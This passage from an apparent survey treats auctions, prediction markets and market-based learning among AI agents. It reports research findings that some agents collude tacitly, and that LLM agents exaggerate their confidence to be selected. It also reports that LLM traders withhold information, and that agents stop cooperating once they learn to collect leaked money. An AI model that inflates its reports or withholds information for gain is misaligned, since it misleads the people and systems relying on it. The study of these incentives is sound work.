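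Coalitions can reduce total welfare when agents want different combinations of items. In the earlier example of the dataset and the computing time, suppose the second and third agents value their items at only 3 each. With honest bids, VCG gives the first agent both items, for a total welfare of 10. If the other two each report a value of 10, they win the items instead, and true total welfare falls to 6. Each pays nothing, because the others' total reported value is 10 whether or not it takes part.

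A single principal who wanted both items could do the same by registering two agents under different names. VCG makes honest bidding the best choice for each registered bidder, but it doesn't protect against one principal controlling several bidders. Software can open accounts easily, so a VCG market for AI agents would need a way to link each account to its principal.

The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that learning agents can reach prices above the competitive level even without communicating, and that the classical definitions of resistance to coalitions do not cover this.

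### Bidders that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied repeated auctions between two Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the present and future payoff from each possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and after each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made. The item was worth 1 to both bidders, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

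In a single auction, the equilibrium is for both bidders to bid 0.95 under either payment rule. Across 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, the learners reached this equilibrium in second-price auctions, where average revenue was 0.95. Average revenue in first-price auctions was 0.24. Both bidders valued the item equally, so the low bids moved money from the seller to the bidders without changing total welfare.

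The low bids come from a cycle. Suppose both learners are bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time. One tries 0.35, starts winning every auction and sticks with it. The other now keeps losing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each again wins half the time but pays more, and its old estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.30 is still higher than what it now earns. Eventually both go back to 0.30 or lower. Second-price auctions don't push bids down in this way, because a winner pays the same whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95.

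Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether second-price auctions did better because they have a dominant strategy. They tried rules under which the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the losing bid. None of these rules has a dominant strategy, but bidding stayed competitive when most of the weight was on the losing bid.

Better feedback also made first-price auctions competitive. If the auctioneer reveals the highest competing bid, a learner can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After a move to 0.35, each learner can see that 0.30 would now lose, so it has no reason to go back. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google started giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions to first-price. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that algorithms that can remember their rivals' bids might use the same information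 to collude.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) traces the collusive result to the learners' very high starting estimates. In the experiments in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the payment rule barely affected revenue with basic Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which use information about the current auction, while first-price auctions earned more with pacing algorithms, which adjust bids to spread out a budget.

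### Lying to one's own agent

An advertiser often enters a value into a program that then bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* whether users should give such programs their true values. They mainly studied agents using multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm that gradually shifts towards the bids that would have done best so far.

In a second-price auction between users with values of 1 and 0.5, the first user's agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The other agent then earns zero from any bid up to its value, so it never learns to bid the full 0.5. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, so the winner pays about 0.27 on average.

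This gives some users a reason to lie. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports it honestly always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user claims a value of 1 instead, the user's agent wins almost every auction at a price of about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13. The item then goes to the user who values it less, so total welfare falls by 0.1 per auction.

In a first-price auction, the stronger agent has a reason to lower its bid. But whenever that bid drops below 0.5, the weaker agent can win at a profit, so the weaker agent keeps learning to bid close to its full value. The price settles near 0.5, and a user with a value of 0.4 would lose money by exaggerating it. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two agents that use no-regret learning algorithms from a broad class that rarely chooses bids with poor past results, provided that the agents' bidding pattern stabilizes.

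*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) also finds that the losing learner in a second-price auction gets no signal and bids at random. It studies auctions that occasionally switch to a different rule at random. If the new rule sometimes lets the losing learner win, that learner gets a signal again.

### Why the two results differ

In second-price auctions, the results differ because of the bidders' values. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same value, so a losing agent could always gain by bidding higher, which pushed bids up to 0.95. When the values are 1 and 0.5, the agent with the lower value cannot profit from outbidding the other, so it no longer pushes bids up.

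In first-price auctions, the main difference between basic Q-learning and multiplicative weights is feedback. Basic Q-learners receive only the result of their own bid, whereas multiplicative weights compares all possible bids after every auction. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their Q-learners the information needed for that comparison, bids became competitive, much as Kolumbus and Nisan found.

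*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general condition for when users should be honest with their agents. A user can gain by lying exactly when the truth does not lead the agent to the best bid that any report could produce. For example, suppose an agent bids whatever value the user enters, the user's value is 10, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Honesty is best in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, an honest user wins but pays 10 and gains nothing. Entering 5 instead gives the user a half chance of gaining 5, or 2.5 on average.

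With this simple agent, users have a reason to lie to it in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones, the reverse of what Kolumbus and Nisan found for learning agents. A designer therefore cannot predict from the payment rule alone whether users will be honest. In the revelation principle, users can safely be honest with the coordinator because it plays their own equilibrium strategy for them, but a real bidding agent may not.

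### Do language models bid truthfully?

Language models can reason about an auction's rules, but older models often failed to work out that honest bidding was their best choice. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The study compared sealed bids with a rising clock, which uses the same payment rule but raises the price in steps while each agent decides whether to stay in or leave.

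| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The LLM bidders' most common plan in the sealed-bid auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only in a first-price auction. People tend to bid above value instead. In one of the experiments that *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison, about half of participants bid their value and about 40% bid more.

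The clock helps because an agent no longer has to consider every possible set of rival bids. While the price is below what the item is worth to the agent, it cannot lose by staying in or gain by leaving. Explanations also helped. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that their bid determined whether they won and not what they paid, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents' bids made the error larger.

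More capable models bid almost perfectly under the standard description of the rules. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also did so under every other wording tested. Claude Sonnet 5 bid its exact value until the experimenters described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its average error then rose to $8.70, largely because it often worked out the correct strategy for a first-price auction instead.

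*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It proves that if an agent's preferences depend on its prompt, then for any payments there are prompts under which honesty is not a dominant strategy. The usual proof for VCG assumes that each agent has one fixed set of values. The theorem shows only that such prompts exist, so its practical importance depends on how much an agent's valuations change with the wording of its prompt.

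Untruthful bids do not always reduce welfare. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one small Llama model won with a truthful bid in 1 of 30 auctions, and another did so in all 30. Every auction still had an efficient outcome because the first model's errors were too small to change who won.

Models can also exaggerate when the rules reward it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that reported their confidence in an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When told that the most confident agent would be selected and rewarded, they raised their reports by an average of 0.218. Adding a payment for accurate confidence cut the average increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to be selected. The combined rule was not incentive compatible because selection still favoured exaggeration.

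## Does a prediction market of learning agents minimise one overall error?

A prediction market rewards agents only for improving the forecast, unlike the combined rule in the last experiment. Agents trade a contract that pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. An agent that puts the probability at 0.8 expects to profit by buying at any price below 0.8, and its purchases push the price up.

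As Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, these markets exist to gather information, so a sponsor may be willing to run one at a loss. The subsidy also encourages trade. If agents can trade only with one another, one agent's gain is another's loss, and a rational agent should suspect that anyone who takes the other side knows something it doesn't. Sponsors therefore often use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. Agents can trade with it at any time, and the sponsor pays for their information by covering the market maker's losses.

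### Paying agents to improve the forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if an honest report brings the highest expected payment. The logarithmic rule pays b ln r, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and b sets the size of the payments. An agent that believes the probability is p and reports r expects

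b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

The slope of this with respect to r is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only when r = p, so honest reporting is best.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turns scoring rules into markets. Anyone can replace the current forecast by agreeing to pay the old forecast's score and receive the new one's. Suppose the score is b times the natural log of the probability given to the actual outcome, b is 100, and the forecast starts at 0.5. One agent raises it to 0.8 and a second raises it to 0.9. If the event happens, the first gains 100 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 47, and the second gains about 12. If it doesn't, they lose about 92 and 69.

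The score for 0.8 cancels out, because the second agent pays what the first receives. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many agents trade. If the market starts with equal probabilities on m outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b ln m, which is about 69 here.

The same mechanism can sell contracts. If agents hold q<sub>i</sub> contracts on outcome i, the cost function is

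C(q) = b ln Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>/b</sup>

An agent pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The price of contract i is e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>/b</sup> divided by the sum of these terms for all outcomes. To move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, the first agent pays about 92 for about 139 contracts. If the event happens, it receives 139 and makes the same profit of 47. With a higher b, agents must buy more to move the price and the sponsor can lose more.

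### How separate trades lower one function

Chen and Vaughan (2010) showed in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that any market maker of this kind with bounded losses works as a no-regret learning algorithm. Their result concerns the pricing formula, not the agents' goals. Hu and Storkey (2014) added the agents in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* and found a function that all the agents lower by trading.

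In their model, X<sub>n</sub> is the payoff from the contracts that agent n holds, which depends on the outcome. The agent's risk measure, ρ<sub>n</sub>, expresses in money how risky this position is for it, and lower is better. Y is the sum of all the agents' positions, and c is the market maker's cost function. The function is

L = c(Y) + Σ<sub>n</sub> ρ<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>)

The core of the proof takes three steps:

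- When agent n buys an extra position ΔX, it pays c(Y + ΔX) − c(Y).
- A risk measure treats cash simply, in that losing 1 for certain raises risk by exactly 1. The purchase therefore changes the agent's risk by ρ<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub> + ΔX) − ρ<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>), plus the price it pays.
- Only the market maker takes the other side, so no other agent's position changes, and L changes by exactly the same amount as agent n's risk.

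L is therefore a potential, like the one for the two self-driving cars. Unlike that one, it also sums what the agents care about, since it differs only by a constant from their total risk with cash included. It leaves out the sponsor's losses, so it is not total welfare.

For example, one agent might believe the probability is 0.8 and another that it is 0.4. Both use the entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[e<sup>−θX</sup>], where E is the average under the agent's own beliefs and θ is its risk aversion. With θ and b both equal to 1, they take turns trading as follows.

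| Trade | Trader's belief | Price afterwards | Fall in trader's risk | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.105 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.536 | 0.074 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.603 | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.570 | 0.005 | 0.491 |

The price swings by smaller and smaller amounts and settles at 0.581, where L reaches its minimum of 0.489. Neither agent knows the other's belief or tries to lower L.

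### An error measured against beliefs

Hu and Storkey also show what this minimum means for the forecast. In a market like the one above, the final price gives the distribution P that minimises

b D(P‖P<sub>0</sub>) + Σ<sub>n</sub> (1/θ<sub>n</sub>) D(P‖P<sub>n</sub>)

P<sub>n</sub> is agent n's belief, and P<sub>0</sub> gives every outcome the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. So the market minimises one overall error, which measures how far its prices are from the agents' beliefs. If every agent puts an event's probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, trading will bring the price close to 0.9.

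In *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) split a market's forecast error into three parts. One part, sampling error, comes from the agents' imperfect information and vanishes as more agents with independent errors join. That independence is as doubtful here as it was for the shopping agents, since *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that language models tended to be wrong on the same questions.

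Market-maker bias is the pull of the pricing formula towards its starting forecast. The two agents above would settle at 0.620 if they traded directly with each other, but the market maker keeps the price at 0.581. Cutting b to 0.1 would raise the price to 0.615. Convergence error is the distance between the current price and the price at which trading would settle. A low b makes this error worse, because small purchases swing the price towards the last trader's forecast and the price takes more trades to settle.

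### What the result assumes

The second step of the proof fails if an agent's attitude to risk depends on its wealth. An agent that bets more as it gets richer doesn't treat a payment as a simple addition to risk, so its gain from a trade no longer equals the fall in L.

The market maker must also charge the same for 20 contracts whether an agent buys them together or in two lots of 10. A fixed fee per trade breaks this rule. With a fee of 0.01 in the example above, trading would stop after the third trade, at a price of 0.603, because the fourth would lower the agent's risk by only 0.005.

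For learning agents, the most doubtful assumption is that risk measures stay fixed. Risk measures contain the agents' beliefs, so L changes whenever an agent learns from the news or the price. Trades then reduce an objective that keeps changing. The model also assumes that each agent minimises its present risk without planning later trades.

If the agents' risk measures are not convex, L can have several low points, and trading may stop at one that isn't the lowest. A risk measure is convex if the risk of a mix of two positions is never greater than the weighted average of their separate risks. Value at risk, the loss that a position will exceed only with some small probability, is a common risk measure that is not convex.

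Hu and Storkey did not prove that the market converges. In their simulations, L converged after about 300 trades with 10 agents, but the price showed no sign of converging within 500 trades with 100 agents. Frongillo and Reid (2014) proved convergence in *Risk Dynamics in Trade Networks* for agents with smooth, convex risk measures and strict risk aversion. The expected distance from the minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of trades. Agents needn't find their best trade each time, as long as every trade achieves some fixed fraction of the improvement that a simple optimisation step would.

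The proof also covers agents that trade directly with their neighbours in a network. Any connected network leads to the same minimum and the same price, but the division of the gains can differ. In simulations with 200 agents trading in pairs, those with more trading partners ended up with a much larger share.

### Kelly bettors and Bayes' rule

The Kelly criterion is a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. Kelly bettors stake more as they get richer, so Hu and Storkey's result doesn't cover them. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) found in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the price in a market of Kelly bettors is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

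Suppose two agents each hold half the wealth and assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. The first stakes (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half its wealth, on the event. The second stakes (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or a third of its wealth, against it. These stakes buy equal numbers of opposing contracts, so the market clears. If the event happens, the first agent ends with 2/3 of the wealth and the second with 1/3. If it doesn't, they end with 1/4 and 3/4.

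Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if we treat each agent as a hypothesis and its wealth share as the probability that it is right. After the event happens, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3. Even if neither agent learns from the outcome, the next price will rise from 0.6 to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67, because the first agent now holds more of the wealth.

The same rule makes the price track the best forecaster. Each round multiplies an agent's wealth share by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave. Measure errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. After any number of rounds, an agent that began with share w<sub>i</sub> has

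w<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>(market's total loss − agent's total loss)</sup>

No share can exceed 1, so

market's total loss ≤ agent's total loss + ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>)

With 100 equally rich agents, the market's total loss across all rounds exceeds the best agent's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.005 per round. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that well-run prediction markets have no price of anarchy, though this refers to forecasting accuracy and not to total welfare. The bound also compares the market only with its best agent, which may be a poor forecaster.

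The proof assumes that agents ignore their own effect on the price and all follow the Kelly rule. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to staking the full amount as if their belief were an average of their actual belief and the market price. When 100 simulated agents staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and depended too much on recent outcomes. If some agents follow other rules, a Kelly bettor may gain wealth despite forecasting worse than they do, which makes the price less accurate.

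### Agents that withhold or distort information

Under Hanson's mechanism, a risk-neutral agent that trades once does best by being honest, but an agent that can trade again may gain by bluffing. Suppose b is 100, the price is 0.5 and an agent believes the probability is 0.9. It first lowers the price to 0.1. If nobody reacts and it then raises the price to 0.9, it earns the same as if it had traded honestly, because the intermediate scores cancel. But if another agent mistakes the bluff for evidence and lowers the price to 0.05, the first agent can raise the price from there to 0.9. If the event happens, the first agent earns 128 instead of the 59 from honest trading, and the agent it misled loses the difference.

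Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the agents' signals are related. Chen and Pennock describe a result for agents that trade in a fixed order. If the agents' signals are independent given the outcome, like two noisy tests for the same fault, the only equilibrium is for everyone to reveal what they know at the first opportunity. If the signals are independent pieces of information that jointly determine the outcome, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and there is no equilibrium in which agents reveal everything within a finite number of trades. Lowering b over time can help, because it reduces what agents earn by waiting.

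The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that markets can still end up with the right price when agents don't reveal everything at once, provided the contract is separable. Separability rules out cases in which every agent, given its private information, expects the contract to be worth its current price while the true value is still uncertain. For example, suppose a contract pays 1 if two coins match, and each of two agents sees one coin. Each puts the probability at 0.5 whatever it sees, so neither trades at a price of 0.5, even though together they know whether the coins match. A contract that pays only if both coins are heads is separable, because an agent that sees tails knows the contract is worthless and will sell.

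In every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by everyone's combined information. As long as the price is wrong, some agent can expect to profit by moving it. If the contract is not separable, the price does not approach that value for some starting beliefs and equilibria. The theorem allows unlimited trading and assumes that agents reason perfectly about what others know.

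Galanis (2026) tested how language models handle this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three agents received yes-or-no signals and traded through Hanson's mechanism in four versions, all separable. In the easiest version, each agent saw one of three signals, and the contract paid if at least two were yes. If the first agent sees a yes, it moves the price to 0.75, and a second agent that also has a yes can infer that the contract will pay.

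In the hardest version, the contract paid if exactly two of three signals were yes, and each agent saw two of them. All three were yes, so the first two agents should each choose a price of 0.5. The third must work out that the second agent would have moved the price to 1 if the signal hidden from the third had been a no. The unchanged price therefore means the hidden signal is a yes and the contract is worthless.

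In the January 2026 markets, the median probability on the right answer was close to 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest. The most capable models available that April did better in the first three versions. In the hardest, they failed about as often as the January models, but more of their failures were prices near 0.5 rather than confident mistakes. Agents held back information, and in 99% of the January markets their public comments were shorter on average than their private reasoning. However, neither allowing comments nor telling agents to plan ahead had a significant effect on accuracy. The failures in the hardest version are more consistent with limited reasoning about other agents than with successful deception.

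### Who pays for research?

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if a price already reveals all information, an agent that pays for research can't earn the money back. Nobody would then do research, so the price would have no information to reveal. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies this argument to prediction markets and concludes that some mispricing must persist to reward informed traders.

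In Hanson's market, an agent that correctly moves the price from r to p expects to earn b times the divergence between the two forecasts. Suppose b is 100 and research costing 15 would show that the probability is 0.8. If the price is 0.5, the agent expects to earn about 19 from the research, so it is worth doing. If the price is already 0.75, the agent expects to earn only 0.7, so it skips the research and the price stays at 0.75. The sponsor could make the research worthwhile by raising b above 2,100, but could then lose up to almost 1,500 instead of 69.

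Each further gain in accuracy therefore costs more in subsidy. Averaging the agents' forecasts may be cheaper. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the case for a market is weakest when cooperative forecasters will share their judgments cheaply, and strongest when information is costly, scattered and held by people with their own interests.

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer raised the opposite concern, that traders may have too much reason to do research. Suppose a company will announce at noon whether it met a target. An agent spends 10 to find out an hour early, moves the price from 0.5 almost to the right answer, and earns nearly 69 from the sponsor. If nobody uses the more accurate price to make a decision in that hour, the payment only transfers money, and total welfare falls by the 10 spent on research.

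A sponsor can reduce this waste by choosing questions on which an early answer changes a decision, such as where a flu outbreak will start. But Chen and colleagues report that no current market mechanism aligns the private profit from information with its social value. Paying agents directly for new evidence is one possible remedy.

### Could markets train AI systems?

If trading minimises a function, a designer can choose the function first and build the market to match. Hu and Storkey do this for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from several features. They assign one agent to each feature, and the number of contracts an agent holds is the weight on its feature. The market maker's cost function is the average prediction error, and each agent's risk grows with the square of its holding, which discourages large weights. L is then the usual training objective.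 If agents make small improving trades, the market carries out coordinate descent, an existing algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time.

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose AI systems whose decisions come from an internal market of simple programs, in which useful programs gain wealth and influence. They prove that such a market can reproduce the calculations of a standard type of neural network, with the programs acting as its layers. Prices can also play a role similar to backpropagation, the usual method for finding how each part of a network affects its final error. If a program turns one unit of input into two units of output that sell for 3 each, that unit of input is worth 6 to the program. Passing values back through a chain of programs this way is the same calculation as the chain rule in calculus.

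They expect a market to have two main advantages. A standard network performs the same number of steps for an easy question as for a hard one, while a market could bring in more programs for a hard one. A market could also improve any part of the system, including its structure and training settings, because a program that proposes a useful change would profit from it. The second claim is informal, and they say it still needs a precise mathematical statement.

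Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also admit serious practical obstacles. Backpropagation calculates which way to change each weight, whereas a market would have to try out large numbers of programs blindly and keep many more in memory than it uses. When programs trade several goods that complement or replace one another, finding prices that clear the market is often computationally intractable. They suggest using backpropagation by default and a market only to change the network's structure, or using language models that can already do useful work as the traders. They had not yet established when their markets would converge or find the best policy. Frongillo and Reid's proof doesn't answer that question, because it covers agents that trade to reduce their own risk, whereas these programs follow fixed rules for bidding and acting.

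## Can agents that buy the right to act solve a task together?

The internal markets that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose descend from experiments that began in the 1980s. In these experiments, agents work on one task and hold an auction before each step for the right to take it. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. It then takes its step, collects any reward that results, and receives the winning bid for the next step.

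Suppose agent A pays the house (the designer's account) 3 for the right to take the first step. Agent B pays A 6 for the right to take the second step, finishes the task and earns a reward of 10. A makes a profit of 3 and B makes 4. A never receives the reward, but it makes money because its step left the task in a state worth 6 to B. If A had done its step badly and B had bid only 2, A would have lost 1.

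If the agent at step t bids b<sub>t</sub> and earns a reward of r<sub>t</sub>, its profit is

r<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>t+1</sub> − b<sub>t</sub>

The first bid goes to the house, but agents pay every later bid to each other, so those bids cancel out in the group's total. Together the agents earn the total reward minus the first bid, which is 10 − 3 = 7 here. The group can make more money only by earning more reward or paying the house less.

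The credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier steps deserve credit for a later success. With difference rewards, the designer solves it by estimating what would have happened without each agent. In a chain of auctions, the next bidder makes a similar estimate when it decides how much to pay.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland called this way of passing payments backwards the bucket brigade. His agents were simple rules called classifiers, which posted messages in response to certain patterns. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) that each classifier's store of money determined its bid. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the classifiers that had been active one step earlier.

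Holland's system had loopholes. Money could be created from nothing, and all the classifiers active at the moment of success usually shared the reward. Suppose ten classifiers share a reward of 10. If an eleventh joins and does damage that lowers the reward to 9, it still collects about 0.8, while each of the other ten drops from 1 to about 0.8. Classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few agents.

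Eric Baum tried to close these loopholes with the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices combine knowledge no central planner could collect. According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), prices in the machine come to estimate the future reward from using each agent, and a new agent can enter only if it promises more than its direct competitors.

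*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version that starts from random computer code. Before each auction, every agent simulates its own actions and estimates the value of the state they would lead to. It bids this estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. An agent that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting capital and takes a share of its profits, typically a tenth. Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they use, and the system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

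The design follows three rules, and Baum and Durdanovic report what happens when a system breaks them.

- **Everything has an owner.** The winner of an auction owns the whole task until the next sale, so nobody else can act on it or claim the reward. Holland's shared rewards broke this rule.
- **Sales are voluntary.** An owner can keep the task by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it would be paying itself. In one experiment, the system instead chose winners at random, with probabilities proportional to their bids. An agent bidding 2 against a rival's 6 would then win a quarter of the time, and the owner would have to accept the lower price. This version never solved problems with more than six blocks in the test described below.
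- **Trades conserve money.** Whatever one agent pays, another receives. When bugs or outside funding created extra money, the agents learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the task. When money drained out too fast, the economy collapsed into more or less random agents.

Long chains are especially sensitive to leaks. Baum explains in *What Is Thought?* (quoted in Somers, 2010, *Compuchemical Economies*) that a leak bankrupts the agents at the start of a chain. If 5% of every payment disappears, a reward of 10 shrinks to about 0.06 after passing back through 100 agents.

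The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. It earned a reward only if the copy was correct when it declared the puzzle finished. In the best run, the system solved almost 90% of puzzles with a target stack of 200 blocks. Some agents cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand others added correct ones in different ways, and a few specialised in declaring the puzzle finished. None of the other learning methods Baum and Durdanovic tried got beyond eight blocks.

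The 200-block result depended on a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the economy reached about 50 blocks in one set of runs. On other puzzles it learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, and across several runs it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the sliding-car game Rush Hour. Progress stopped when the next improvement required a piece of code too long to find by random mutation.

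Baum and Durdanovic found their system largely insensitive to its settings, but Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing a related version. Their attempt typically stalled at stacks of five blocks. A known solution that they installed by hand reliably built stacks of 30, but progress slowed sharply once they let agents create children, probably because the new agents always won their auctions. They had changed some details of the design, so this was not an exact replication, but the results suggest that the three rules are not enough to make such an economy stable.

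### When truthful bids lead to the best actions

These early systems had no proof that agents seeking their own profit would also maximise the designer's reward. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* for a version that uses second-price (Vickrey) auctions.

The proof relies on the optimal action value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is the total future reward expected if a particular agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. If every agent bids its optimal action value, the highest bidder is always the best agent to act, so the group follows the best possible plan.

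Agents don't know these values in advance. Acting is worth the immediate reward plus the highest bid at the next step, so its value to an agent depends on how later agents bid. Because of this, truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy here, unlike in a single second-price auction, but it is still an equilibrium.

If the task has a fixed number of steps, we can work backwards to show that agents should bid truthfully. At the last step, acting is worth only the reward it brings, so agents should bid that amount. Agents at the step before can then expect the correct price for their work, so they should bid truthfully too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

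But the payments may not balance. Suppose B would earn 10 by taking the last step and its only rival, C, would earn 8. With truthful bids, B wins and pays 8, but A should receive 10, because its work made that 10 possible. Someone has to supply the missing 2. B could also bid 1,000 without paying any more, which would make A's step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

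Paying A only the 8 that B pays would conserve money, but it could lead to the wrong plan. Suppose a rival of A, D, can prepare the task differently, so that either of two agents could finish it for a reward of 9. D would then receive 9 for its work and A only 8, so D would win the first auction and the group would earn 9 instead of 10.

Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent a duplicate. B's duplicate also bids 10, so B pays 10 and A receives 10. Money is conserved, and A's income matches the true value of its step.

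Duplicates can also discourage agents from bidding far more than a step is worth to them. Suppose two agents value a step at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. This is an equilibrium, because the first agent wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. The worse agent therefore keeps acting. A duplicate that sometimes bids high would make this strategy costly. But the proof shows only that truthful bidding is an equilibrium, not that learning agents will reach it.

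In one experiment, agents could move left or right along a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end. Without duplicate agents, agents under both money-conserving rules learned to bid almost nothing, so hardly any of the reward passed back along the chain. When the previous agent received the highest bid but the winner paid only the second-highest, bubbles appeared, and agents that moved left sometimes outbid those that moved right. The group learned fastest with duplicates and a rule that made the winner pay the second-highest bid to the previous agent.

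Chang and colleagues then gave the agents more complex skills. In a simulated building with two rooms, each agent controlled a routine such as opening a door or walking to a coloured goal. When the experimenters moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same routines. In another test, agents took turns rotating and shifting images of handwritten digits so that an existing program could recognise them, and succeeded about 93% of the time.

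### Economies of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the small programs of the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents in an economy run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts. Each prompt includes a trigger for judging whether the agent is suited to the current state of the task, and instructions for how to act. Each agent also has some wealth and a fixed bid.

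The highest bidder among the triggered agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It replaces them with agents whose prompts are either variations on the richest agents' prompts or corrected versions of the prompts that failed.

When a new agent first becomes eligible to act, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, so it always gets to act at least once. Suppose a certain step is worth 5 and the current winner bids 3. A newcomer that does the step equally well enters at 3.1, wins and makes a profit of 1.9 each time. Others then enter at 3.2, 3.3 and so on. An agent that enters at 5.1 loses money whenever it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best agent for that step if payoffs don't drift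 and nearly optimal newcomers keep appearing.

They tested the system on five tasks: mathematics problems, questions about company finances, open-ended scientific questions, computer chip design, and reducing the cost of moving data between computers. Some of the headline results are the best of several runs. The table gives averages where they are available.

| Task | Average run | Best run | Comparison |
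|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Finance-Agent-Bench | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| FrontierScience-Research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average and 5.0% best, agents that share experience |
| Cloudcast data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

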